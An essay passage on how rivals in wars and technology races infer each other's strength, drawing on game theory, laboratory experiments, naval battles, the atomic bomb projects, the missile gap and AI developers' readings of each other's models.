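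Shared evidence can close such a gap, but not immediately. Suppose each new experiment in the two firms' field favours the better method by 2 to 1. Once the first firm's method is three results ahead, the first firm's belief in it has risen from 0.70 to 0.95 and the second firm's from 0.30 to 0.77. At five results ahead, the beliefs are 0.99 and 0.93. This may help explain why, in Smith and Stam's model, later disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, and why any new fighting is likely to be shorter if the last war was long and costly.

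Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that Smith and Stam had no need to give up the common prior. Smith and Stam had argued that countries with a common prior must reach the same beliefs when they observe the same information, which real countries often fail to do. Fey and Ramsay answer with counterexamples. In one of them there are six equally likely situations, and country A would win a war against country B only in situations 1 and 2. The truth is situation 2. The countries have different histories and advisers, so they have ruled out different possibilities:

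| | Situations A thinks possible | A's estimate that A would win | Situations B thinks possible | B's estimate that A would win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 | 2, 3, 5 | 1/3 |
| After both learn that it isn't 3 | 2, 5, 6 | 1/3 | 2, 5 | 1/2 |

The two countries start in agreement but end up disagreeing after seeing the same fact, because it is new only to B. So when a published result encourages one racer but doesn't affect another, an observer can't conclude that they have different priors.

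The example shows how rational countries can disagree, but not how they could go to war over it. Fey and Ramsay accept that a common prior rules out a war that both sides know is coming and know is worse than some available deal. Their deeper objection is that different priors explain too little. If priors come from education, culture and experience, they reflect information, and a theorist should model them that way. If priors have no such source, attributing wars to different priors is like saying that nations fight because they like to. Smith and Stam (2006) replied that they still thought it worthwhile to depart from the common prior.

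If rivals disagree because they have different information, a full exchange of evidence should bring their views together, whereas rivals with different priors will still disagree afterward. An observer could sometimes check whether the disagreement continues, but couldn't be sure that different priors were the cause, since a side that handles evidence badly might also go on disagreeing.

### Settling now or waiting to be proved right

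The economist Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Bargaining without a Common Prior* (2003) that two sides with different priors may still settle at once. The bargainers in his model are optimistic about their future bargaining power, meaning their chance of making the next offer. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and loses a tenth of its value with every round of delay. In each round, chance decides who makes the offer, and each side thinks it has an 80% chance of being chosen. Whoever makes the offer in the last round can take everything.

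| Rounds left after this one | What each side expects from waiting | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 | wait |
| 2 | 0.65 | 1.30 | wait |
| 4 | 0.52 | 1.05 | wait |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.94 | settle |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.93 | settle |

Each side holds out for the chance to dictate terms when the deadline is near, but not when it is far away, because they would lose too much by waiting. The right to make an earlier offer isn't worth much either, because the other side would be just as hopeful about the rounds after that and would want compensation for giving them up. Yildiz proves that if both sides will stay optimistic for long enough, they agree immediately.

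*Waiting to Persuade* (2004) shows that the prospect of learning can bring the delay back. Suppose both sides know that an event in the next round will reveal which of them is stronger, and that the stronger side will then get 0.8 of the prize. If each is 80% sure that it is the stronger, each expects 0.68, which is worth 0.61 today. Those expectations add up to 1.22, more than the whole prize, so both sides wait, each expecting the event to change the other's mind.

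A forthcoming public test can therefore delay a deal between racers until the result is known, whereas rivals who expect to keep disagreeing for decades have less reason to wait. Yildiz's bargainers get nothing until they agree, but a racer who thinks it can win the whole prize by carrying on has a further reason to refuse a deal.

### Doubt about what the rival knows

Even if two sides know the true odds, each may not know that the other knows them. *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* illustrates such problems with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver can try to win by throwing her steering wheel out of the window. If the other driver wrongly thinks that she has hidden a spare, he won't believe that she can't steer. If she doesn't know he thinks this, she may throw out her wheel and still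 fail to make him swerve.

The political scientist Thomas Chadefaux has modelled the same difficulty between states and argues that doubt about a rival's information is enough to cause a war. The earlier example shows how this could happen. A strong state wins with probability 3/4 and a weak one with probability 1/4, and war costs each side 0.1. A rival that knows the state is weak will concede at most 0.35 to avoid war, while a rival that doesn't know, and thinks the state is 80% likely to be strong, will concede up to 0.75.

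A weak state can therefore ask for 0.35, which any rival will accept, or bluff by asking for 0.75. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that its rival knows it is weak, bluffing has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.51, so it bluffs. If the rival does know, it refuses and they fight, even though both sides know that the weak state has a one-in-four chance of winning and both would prefer a settlement giving it any share between 0.15 and 0.35. They fight because the weak state doesn't know that its rival knows it is weak.

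Chadefaux's example is the Iraq war of 2003. Iraq had no stockpiles of the chemical and biological weapons that the United States accused it of hiding. A government in that position has to guess whether its accuser knows the truth. If it thinks the accuser knows, it may see the accusation as a pretext and have little reason to prove its innocence. If it thinks the accuser is unsure, it may prefer to maintain the doubt as a deterrent. Explanations like this are hard to test against history because they require records of both what leaders knew and what they thought the other side knew.

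If a trailing rival knows it is behind and keeps racing, it probably has some reason for hope. But if it doesn't know, its persistence shows very little, and the leader might end the race by revealing its lead.

### Cursedness

The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed a way to measure how badly people draw these inferences in *Cursed Equilibrium* (2005). A cursed player predicts correctly how often others take each action but underestimates how far their actions depend on what they know. The degree of cursedness, χ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the player draws the full inference, and at 1 the player draws none. In between, the player's belief is a weighted average:

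belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × correct posterior

Suppose that seeing a rival race should raise a firm's belief that the rival is strong from 0.5 to 0.75. With a cursedness of 0.5, the firm would raise its belief only to 0.625. If the rival left, the firm would lower its belief to about 0.31 instead of 0.125. A cursed firm thus gives too little weight to both a rival's persistence and its exit.

In the dice game, Alice and Bob should never play, because each should realise that the other agrees only on high numbers. Cursed players fail to adjust fully for this. Take a cost of 0.05 and suppose that both agree only on a 5 or a 6. A player with a 5 would gain 1/2 on average against all possible numbers but lose 1/2 against the numbers that agree. With a cursedness of χ, the player expects χ/2 − (1 − χ)/2, which covers the cost if χ is at least 0.55. The same calculation for other numbers gives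 the least cursedness that can keep each pattern of play going:

| Numbers on which both agree | Least cursedness needed | How often they play |
|---|---|---|
| 6 only | 0.06 | 3% |
| 5 or 6 | 0.55 | 11% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 0.86 | 25% |

A small amount of cursedness therefore permits only a little mutual optimism. The naive pattern, in which they play a quarter of the time, arises only if both players miss almost the whole inference. A fully cursed player with a 4 then expects to gain about 0.12 whenever Bob agrees, but actually loses about 0.72.

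If either player can start the game alone, the same error makes people too peaceful. Rational players would then play on 35 of the 36 possible pairs of numbers. Fully cursed players still choose to play only on a 4 or higher, because they don't realise that a player who declines probably has a low number. As a result, the game is played only three-quarters of the time. Cursedness can also keep a firm out of a research race. In the earlier example, a firm with an unfavourable test result should raise its belief in a project from 0.22 to 0.43 when it sees a rival racing, and start work. A fully cursed firm leaves its belief at 0.22 and stays out of the race.

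*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (2019) shows that a similar oversight can create mutual optimism before anyone has acted. Each of two countries is equally likely to be rich, with resources worth 1, or poor, with nothing. In peace each keeps what it has, and the winner of a war takes everything. A rich country has an even chance of beating another rich country and, say, a 90% chance of beating a poor one. The winner also pays a cost, here 0.05.

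A rich country that thinks the problem through considers the two possible rivals separately. Against a rich rival it has an even chance of winning 1.95, and against a poor one it has a 90% chance of winning 0.95. War is worth 0.915 on average, less than the 1 it has in peace. A naive country correctly works out that its average chance of victory is 70% and the average prize is 1.45, but it then multiplies the two and values war at 1.015. It overlooks that the larger prize comes with the stronger enemy. Two naive rich countries would both prefer war, although fighting the other would be worth only 0.975 on average to each.

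The paper proves that this error always raises the expected value of war if stronger rivals are also more valuable to defeat. The error has no effect if the prize is the same for every rival. The error might therefore matter more for a firm hoping to take over a strong competitor's customers than for one racing for a fixed reward. The main result is about what countries expect from war, and the paper acknowledges that testing how they behave would require a more specific game.

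### A laboratory game with too little fighting

Carrillo and Palfrey tested their compromise game on 56 Princeton students. In each of 40 rounds, the computer assigned every student a new partner and a private strength between 1 and 100, and the students chose whether to fight or retreat. If either partner fought, the stronger got 1 and the weaker got nothing. If both retreated, each got a fixed compromise payoff of 0.5 in some sessions and 0.39 in others. Partners chose at the same time in half of the rounds, and in the other half one saw the other's choice before choosing.

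In theory everyone should fight, because the rivals that retreat are the weak ones. In practice the students fought 56% of the time when compromise paid 0.5 and 64% of the time when it paid 0.39. In some sessions, nearly a quarter of all pairs ended in compromise. Most students followed a simple rule and fought whenever their strength was above some cutpoint, but they set it too high:

| Role | Compromise payoff | Median cutpoint | Most profitable cutpoint, given how others played |
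|---|---|---|---|
| Chose at the same time | 0.39 | 37.5 | 17 |
| Chose at the same time | 0.50 | 45.5 | 26 |
| Chose first | 0.39 | 42.5 | 15 |
| Chose first | 0.50 | 42 | 18 |
| Chose second | 0.39 | 36 | 18 |
| Chose second | 0.50 | 38 | 26 |

These cutpoints suggest cursedness. A fully cursed student would assume that a retreating rival had average strength, and so would fight only with a strength above 39 or 50, depending on the compromise payoff. When both players chose at the same time, the median cutpoints were just below those levels.

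A preference for fairness is a weaker explanation. When compromise paid each student 0.39, a pair received 0.78 in total, but a fight would have paid them 1. Every student also had the same chance of being strong. Students who cared about the total or about equal chances should therefore have fought, yet many retreated.

Cursedness can't explain why students fought more often after seeing a rival retreat than when they had to imagine it, because a cursed player misses the inference equally in both cases. Carrillo and Palfrey got the best fit by combining cursedness with random error, in which people are less likely to make a mistake the more they would lose by it. The difference between seeing and imagining was modest, and only marginally significant once they accounted for the students' strengths. Still, it suggests that a visible decision to stop is easier to interpret than a hypothetical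 one.

Practice didn't help much. Between the first and second halves of each version, the rate of fighting rose significantly in four of six comparisons, but it stayed far below 100%.

### Measuring what people infer

An unexpected choice may come from a faulty belief or from a faulty decision based on a sound belief. In *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, Tingley and Wang (2010) separated the two by paying 96 undergraduates to report their beliefs accurately. In their game, a challenger decides whether to make a demand, and the defender can concede or resist. If the defender resists, the challenger can fight or back down. Each player knows only their own value for fighting, which can be positive or negative and averages 0. A challenger who backed down lost 0.3 in some sessions and 0.1 in others.

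In theory, when the penalty for backing down is large, only challengers with a private value above −0.72 should make a demand, and their average value is 0.94. When the penalty is small, every challenger should make a demand, so a demand should reveal nothing and the defender's estimate should stay at 0. The students' average estimates were 0.77 with the large penalty and 0.58 with the small one. They understood that a demand is better evidence of a willingness to fight when the penalty is large, but the gap between their two estimates was only about a fifth of the predicted gap.

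The high-cost result fits mild cursedness, since a χ of about 0.18 would reduce 0.94 to 0.77. The low-cost result doesn't, because a cursed player, like a fully rational one, would learn nothing from a challenge that everyone makes. Students seem to have inferred too much from a low-cost challenge, though their inference may have been partly reasonable if some low-value challengers stayed out when the theory predicted they would enter. Tingley and Wang conclude that, on the whole, people revise their beliefs in the right direction but not far enough.

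There was less support for a second prediction, that challengers would think resistance showed more resolve when backing down carried a high penalty. The theory predicted estimates of 0.90 when the penalty was high and 0.69 when it was low, but the students' estimates did not differ significantly in the predicted direction. More than nine in ten of the defenders' choices were the best available given the beliefs they reported. This is only a rough check that they acted on those beliefs, because the same choice is best for a wide range of beliefs.

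Other students were better at allowing for what a rival knows. Ali, Mihm and colleagues (2021), in *Adverse and Advantageous Selection in the Laboratory*, compared games in which one player had private information with games in which neither did. The informed player's behaviour could make the other player's prospects better or worse than they first appeared, depending on the game. People behaved very differently when their partner was informed, which suggests that many allowed for the partner's information. More did so when they no longer had to guess how the partner would act.

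The games differ in how much reasoning they require. In these experiments only one player was informed, so the other had to work out what the informed player would do. In the compromise game, each player also has to realise that the rival is drawing the same kind of inference. Real races between secretive rivals are more like the compromise game.

Ali and colleagues also found that people responded more to the inference when it was bad news than when it was good news, and they attribute the difference to learning from payoffs. If the same asymmetry holds in research races, firms may be quicker to see a rival's persistence as a sign that the rival is strong than as an encouraging sign that the goal is achievable.

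### People and language models in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied behaviour in something closer to a technology race. The 340 people who completed the experiment, all recruited online, each played a company racing against one other. In every round, safe development moved a company forward by 1 step, while unsafe development moved it by 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The company in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies split the prize.

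Unsafe choices put only the player who made them at risk. A winner could lose all their earnings from the race in a setback, and the probability of this rose with their share of unsafe choices. The maximum probability was 60% for some pairs and 90% for others, and the experimenters later added a group with a maximum of 10%. After the first round, the share of unsafe choices was about 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups, although the experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful at 90%. The share was 64% in the 10% group. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either.

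The design may explain part of this. In a nine-round race against a rival that always plays safe, a single unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. That choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback when the maximum risk is 90%, and about 7% when the maximum is 60%, so a player who wanted a narrow lead had little reason to treat the two conditions differently.

In analyses they had not planned beforehand, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people tended to copy their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled if the rival had just made one. The effect of falling behind is less certain than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models. For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the estimated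 effect of being behind was in the opposite direction.

The experiment doesn't test whether people can infer a rival's hidden strength, because there was none to infer. Both companies could develop at the same speeds, and each player saw the other's last choice, progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A player could still learn something about what the rival might do next. But copying an unsafe choice requires no inference, since a player might do it just to keep up or retaliate.

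*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the human participants with seven AI language models playing the same race. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and between 73% and 83% for Google's Gemini models. People varied widely, while most of the models kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

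The models also differed in what their choices depended on. The rival's last move was the best predictor of what people would do next, accounting for 48% of the predictive weight in a statistical model. The figure was 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on the gap between the two companies. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as highly tolerant of risk rather than highly averse to it raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way.

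A model's choices may not show that it understands the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules 97% of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, which may not make the same errors. Like the human players, the models saw their rival's progress and past moves, so this study measures reactions too. Pham and colleagues note that the game leaves out uncertainty about real capabilities.

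### From students to governments and firms

Mistakes in the compromise game cost students little. Winning paid 57 cents and losing paid 3 cents. If every rival had used the median cutpoint of 45.5, a student who did the same would have earned only about a cent and a half less per round than with the best possible play. Governments and firms have far more reason to think carefully, and they can pay analysts to do it, but large stakes don't guarantee a correct inference. The oil companies that suffered from the winner's curse employed geologists and had a great deal of money at risk.

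Organisations also decide in groups. Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, varied group size and voting rules in a bluffing game, and the players still departed from the standard prediction. A committee may catch one member's error, but the voting rule also affects whose judgment prevails.

In other respects the laboratory makes the inference easier. The experimenters told every student how they would draw strengths or private values, which gave the students a common prior. Students could still misread a rival, but they had no reason to disagree about how common strong rivals were. The experiments therefore do not test the disagreements that Smith and Stam had in mind. Real leaders may both misread a rival and disagree about how common strong rivals are.

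A closer test of a research race would give each player private evidence about whether a project could succeed, then show them only whether their rival was still working on it. Experimenters could ask players what they believed before and after a rival quit, and vary whether the rival might have stayed because it was capable or because it had favorable evidence. Kydd's arms races would need a different test, in which some players wanted to win and others only feared losing.

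Students in the compromise game saw each rival's strength at the end of every round, but most still set their cutpoints too high after dozens of rounds. A government may face only a few serious races in a generation, and it may never learn the strength of a rival that chose not to compete.

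## What the record of wars and races shows

Experimenters can pay students to report what they believe about a rival. Researchers who study real wars don't have such reports, and leaders' public predictions are a poor substitute. Archives may not settle what leaders believed either. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, notes that after nearly a century of research, historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a quick victory in the west. A proper test also has to cover crises that ended peacefully, which are usually less well documented.

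### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey avoids the problem by looking at who won. He studies naval battles in the age of sail, when a fleet could usually decline to fight without giving up territory. Even a slow fleet might escape if the wind changed. Governments seldom wanted their officers to fight at a disadvantage. In 1745 Captain Savage Mostyn faced two French ships alone and let them go. He asked for a court martial to clear his name, and the court praised him. In 1690 the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones and meant to withdraw, but the Queen ordered him to fight whatever the odds. He lost badly, and his court martial acquitted him.

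Suppose an admiral has visibly fewer guns than his enemy and could leave, but fights anyway. He presumably knows something that makes up for the difference, such as how well his crews can shoot. So a count of the guns should be a poor guide to who will win if both admirals chose to fight, but a good one if either had no choice.

Suppose fleet A appears to have a strength of 20 and fleet B appears to have a strength of 10. Each admiral knows his own fleet's true strength but only the other's apparent strength. Leaving aside losses from battle and retreat, A fights if its true strength is above 10, and B fights if its true strength is above 20. Lindsey models true strength with the least informative distribution whose average matches the fleet's apparent strength, which here is the exponential distribution. Under that distribution, fleets above any threshold exceed it, on average, by the distribution's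 overall average. The A fleets that fight therefore average 10 + 20 = 30 and the B fleets that fight average 20 + 10 = 30, so the battle is even, although A looked twice as strong.

The perfect balance depends on how the two sides' strengths are distributed. If A's strength were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, and B's anything from 0 to 20, B would never be strong enough to fight.

Lindsey collected 92 British battles between 1650 and 1833 with at least four ships on each side. In 34 of them both sides chose to fight. In 20, one side fled and the other caught it. In the remaining 38, at least one side had no way out, had a convoy to protect or had orders to fight regardless. He then compared each side's share of the guns, or of the ships where nobody had recorded the guns, with the share of enemy ships it captured or sank:

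| | One side fought unwillingly | Both sides chose to fight |
|---|---|---|
| Battles | 58 | 34 |
| Rise in the share of enemy ships taken, for each extra 10 percentage points of the guns | 15 points | 1 point |

Errors in the gun counts can't easily explain the difference, because they should have weakened the relationship in both columns. Fleets that could choose whether to fight also chose well, since when only one side wanted the battle, that side took an average of about five more ships than it lost.

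Judging roughly from Lindsey's standard errors, the true figure for mutual battles could be anywhere from about −7 to +9 points. There is stronger evidence of a difference between the columns, which is about 13 points with a range of 5 to 22. In the abstract of his later article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), Lindsey claims only that visible strength is substantially less predictive in mutual battles.

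The contrast may have another cause. A fleet that was free to refuse a battle could often break it off too, so it may have lost few ships even when it was weaker, whereas a trapped fleet could lose everything. Caution could also be dangerous. Admiral Byng was executed in 1757 after a court convicted him of failing to do his utmost against the French, though Lindsey cites the execution to show how dangerous it was to lose.

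Even if Lindsey is right about what the admirals knew, his test can't show that they learned anything from an enemy's willingness to fight, because in his model they don't need to. If a fleeing fleet escapes half the time, turning away from an enemy that means to fight cuts the chance of battle from 100% to 50%, and chasing one that means to flee raises it from zero to 50%. The admiral's choice changes the chance of battle by the same amount in both cases, so he can judge the enemy by the average fleet that looks like it and ignore what its choice reveals. A fully cursed admiral would do the same, and Lindsey notes that prominent behavioural theories give the same solution as the rational one.

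Real admirals often had time to watch an enemy approach. In the example, the commander of an A fleet worth 25 should be glad to meet a B fleet that appears to be worth 10. When he sees it turn to fight, he should raise his estimate of it to 30 and try to get away. Battle records can't show how many commanders changed their minds this way and escaped, because no battle took place.

### Secret allies and long wars

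A secret ally is a military strength that an opponent doesn't know about. Suppose a state would have a 50% chance of winning a war alone and a 65% chance with its ally, and each side would lose 0.05 of the prize's value by fighting. The state then expects war to be worth 0.60 to it, while its opponent, unaware of the ally, expects 0.45. Together they expect 1.05, which is more than the whole prize, so the bargaining range is empty.

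In *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict*, Bas and Schub (2016) found that secret alliances are associated with the onset of conflict. Lindsey objects that a state may seek a secret ally because it already intends to fight, in which case the alliance didn't cause the war. He adds that the state may overrate its ally, and that a record of who fought whom can't distinguish this mistake from justified confidence. He makes the same criticism of Lai (2004), which found that crises more often end in war when states mobilise in secret.

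An opponent could in principle guess from a state's boldness that it has a secret ally. If Bas and Schub's correlation reflects optimism, opponents must often have failed to guess this, or thought other explanations for the boldness were just as likely.

Other researchers have measured uncertainty instead, with conflicting results. Lindsey reports that Reed (2003) found more war between states of similar strength, where the outcome is presumably harder to predict, while an earlier study by Bas and Schub found less conflict when the global balance of power was more uncertain. Neither result is strong evidence about optimism, because two states that have no idea who would win may both be pessimistic about their chances.

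Once a war has begun, each side gets evidence from the fighting. Weisiger (2016), in *Learning from the Battlefield*, dated the battle deaths of every participant in the interstate wars in the standard Correlates of War dataset. Settlement was more likely after more extensive fighting, and countries were more likely to make concessions after their battlefield results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not make settlement more likely.

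The main difficulty is that fighting also kills soldiers and uses up money. A country may settle because it can no longer sustain the war, even if its opinion of the enemy hasn't changed. The finding about short bursts is some evidence against this, because if losses led countries to settle, a sudden rise in losses should have encouraged peace. But exhaustion builds up slowly, just as knowledge does.

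Weisiger also found that some countries revise their beliefs by changing their leaders. New leaders with no political ties to the leader in power when the war began were more likely to take office when the war was going badly, and more likely to end it, especially in autocracies. The old leaders may have misread the evidence, or they may have read it correctly and kept fighting because they would take the blame for a defeat.

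The results of 1,708 battles in 97 interstate wars since 1823 tentatively support the same conclusion. New battlefield results made negotiated settlements more likely, and stagnation made them less likely. But *Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) proves that learning need not bring peace quickly. In the earlier example of the risk-return trade-off, an offerer that thinks its rival is 80% likely to be strong makes a generous offer and avoids war. Suppose the two first fight a skirmish, which a strong rival would lose 25% of the time and a weak one 75%. If the rival loses, the offerer now thinks it is only 57% likely to be strong, and gambles on a low offer. The skirmish therefore raises the overall risk of a full war from zero to 20%.

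Leaders can also disagree about what a failure means. A general who thinks he is testing the strength of a fortress should lose hope with each failed assault, but one who thinks he is using up the enemy's last reserves may expect the next assault to succeed.

### A German bomb that was not coming

A government in a race can reach a wrong conclusion by reasoning badly or by reasoning well from poor evidence. To tell which happened, historians have to compare the evidence it had with what was true. The atomic bomb projects of the Second World War are good cases because historians have since seen much of what each side was hiding.

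*The crucial letter that started the nuclear arms race* (Look and Gaze, 2012) reprints a second letter about uranium that Albert Einstein wrote for the American government in early 1940. He pointed out that German interest in uranium had grown since the war began, and that Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was working on it with chemists at one of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institutes. This evidence about whom Germany employed and where was more specific than the fact that it was still in the race.

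The suspicion that Germany was working on nuclear weapons was reasonable and, at the time, largely right. In *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, Walker (1990) concludes that German fission research was a nuclear weapons programme and that the scientists knew it.

Germany changed course in June 1942, when Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, met the armaments minister, Albert Speer, and expressed doubt about a bomb. According to HistoryNet, he said Germany would need at least two years just to develop the large cyclotrons required to separate enough uranium. Speer replied that his ministry could surely build them, but Heisenberg answered that German physicists had little experience with cyclotrons and would have to start with a small one. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* dates the end of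 the idea of a German bomb to this meeting.

An outsider would have found the change hard to see. Gottstein describes how Speer supported a small reactor project instead, while another physicist, Kurt Diebner, led a separate group at Army Ordnance. Uranium work therefore continued in Germany, some of it under the army. Heisenberg later claimed that he and his colleagues had deliberately misled the government, but Walker rejects accounts based on Heisenberg's claims. Whatever Heisenberg's motives were, the Allies needed to know only that Germany was no longer trying to build a bomb in time for the war.

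Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) reports that Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian scientist spying for the Allies in Berlin, heard about the decision at an informal gathering of physicists that same June. But the Allied intelligence agencies did not share the news with each other. Time's *Heisenberg's War*, a review of a book by the journalist Thomas Powers, adds that the Americans had the facts about the feeble German effort but worried that these were a smoke screen.

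That worry was sensible. Suppose the Americans thought there was a 10% chance that Germany had stopped. Suppose also that they had an 80% chance of hearing so if it had, and a 20% chance of hearing the same story, planted by Germany, if it hadn't. Hearing the story should raise their estimate only to about 31%. A 69% chance that Germany was still working on a weapon that might decide the war was ample reason to carry on. A denial from the Germans themselves would have been even weaker evidence. Heisenberg claimed to have tried to tell the Danish physicist Niels Bohr that German scientists were not building a bomb. The review *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb* suggests that the Allies would probably have taken such a message for disinformation and worked harder.

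So the belief in a German bomb after 1942 was mostly a sound inference from poor evidence. Not sharing Rosbaud's report was an organisational failure, and it kept analysts from checking one source against another.

Better evidence came late in 1944, when an American mission called Alsos captured German papers in Strasbourg and found no sign of a bomb programme close to success. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, continued. Joseph Rotblat (1985), a physicist who left it, wrote in *Leaving the Bomb Project* that he had joined because of the German threat and saw no reason to stay once it was gone. Most of his colleagues stayed. By then the project had other purposes, including the war with Japan, so its continuation was no longer evidence of what Americans thought Germany was doing.

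The German scientists made the opposite mistake. In August 1945, Britain was secretly recording ten of them at Farm Hall, an English country house. The transcripts show that Heisenberg at first refused to believe the news that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The scientists seem to have judged what their rivals could do by what they had managed themselves, although the United States had far greater resources. Their slow progress was evidence that the problem was hard for Germany in wartime, but much weaker evidence that it was hard for everyone.

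### What Flerov read in the silence

Soviet physicists faced a third situation, in which their rivals published nothing on nuclear fission. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Soviet air force, got hold of recent foreign journals and noticed that articles on the subject had disappeared. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* describes how he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret and wrote to Stalin urging that the Soviet Union do the same.

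Flerov was right to read the silence as a sign of secret work. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission. Silence was good evidence here because it was new and covered a single subject on which active researchers had recently been publishing. Suppose Flerov initially saw a 20% chance of a secret programme. Suppose also that the papers had a 90% chance of stopping if there was a programme, and a 10% chance if there wasn't, because physicists might have moved to radar or other war work. The silence then raises the 20% to 69%. Had the Americans kept publishing harmless papers on fission, as Andrew Wiles did with his old results, Flerov would have had much less evidence.

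Flerov had been campaigning for some time when he wrote his letter, though retellings can make it sound like the start of the Soviet bomb. He gave a seminar in Kazan arguing that work on uranium should resume and, as the Nuclear Museum recounts, wrote in 1942 to Igor Kurchatov, who would later lead the Soviet project, about a chain reaction using fast neutrons. Moscow also had spies, and David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes the reports on British atomic research that Soviet intelligence had been receiving since the autumn of 1941. From those reports Moscow could learn things it could not infer from the silence, including which methods the British thought would work.

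### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile and then used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had to work out how many there were. The National Intelligence Estimates they wrote, since declassified, show how far their figures moved:

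| Date | American estimate |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | The Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers now |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers now |

The true number in September 1961 was about four. The gap that Americans had feared did exist, but in their own favour.

The 1958 figures were estimates of how many missiles Soviet industry could produce. They were a reasonable upper limit but a very poor prediction, because the Soviet government didn't use that capacity. Its first missile was huge, took many hours to prepare and needed an enormous launch site, so the government built only a few and waited for a better design. Sputnik was good evidence that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, but very little evidence that they were mass-producing it. Khrushchev's boasts shouldn't have settled the question, since he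 had every reason to make them whether or not they were true.

Those who suspected a large force had a better argument as well. Until 1960 the Americans relied on occasional flights by U-2 spy planes, which covered only part of a vast country, so finding few missile sites proved little. Satellite photographs changed that. Suppose satellites have photographed half of the places where missiles might be and found none. They had a 50% chance of missing a single site, but only about a 3% chance of missing all of five independently placed sites. An analyst who had thought the two cases equally likely should now be 94% sure that there is only one site.

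The armed services continued to read the evidence differently. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, argued for higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers than the rest of the intelligence community. It may have started from a different prior, of the kind Smith and Stam describe, or it may have favored estimates that would justify more missiles. The correction didn't end the race. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so its later build-up is poor evidence of what its leaders believed about Soviet numbers.

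### What AI developers infer about one another

AI companies publish some of their work and sell many of their models, so their rivals have more to look at than Flerov did. They can still draw different conclusions from the same release. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones on reasoning tasks and was far cheaper to use. OpenAI took this as evidence that America's lead was narrow and shrinking in its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that the model underlying R1 performed about as well as American models seven to ten months older, and that its low cost was roughly in line with the rate at which costs were already falling.

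Amodei argues that an ordinary, competent follower would be expected to produce a good, cheap model, so its release shouldn't persuade anyone that the follower is about to overtake the leader. If the cost of training a model of given quality falls to a quarter every year, a company ten months behind can match the leader's earlier model for less than a third of what the leader spent. Both companies used their readings to argue for policies they wanted, so a third party should discount both a little.

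A good model may also depend partly on the work of the rival trying to assess it. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three American security agencies had that month accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of industrial-scale distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. According to Reuters in November, one American official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, Chinese releases show how well the companies can follow but give much less evidence of whether they could lead.

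The size of the gap depends on what one measures. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI had put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Benchmarks can also hide differences between models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried two leading American models on its own everyday work. One scored 17 points higher than the other, although they were roughly tied on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

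All these figures compare models that anyone can use. The leading laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap between private models could be much larger or smaller than the three-month gap between public ones. A company that releases quickly will look stronger than an equally advanced one that waits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes this kind of delay in its model.

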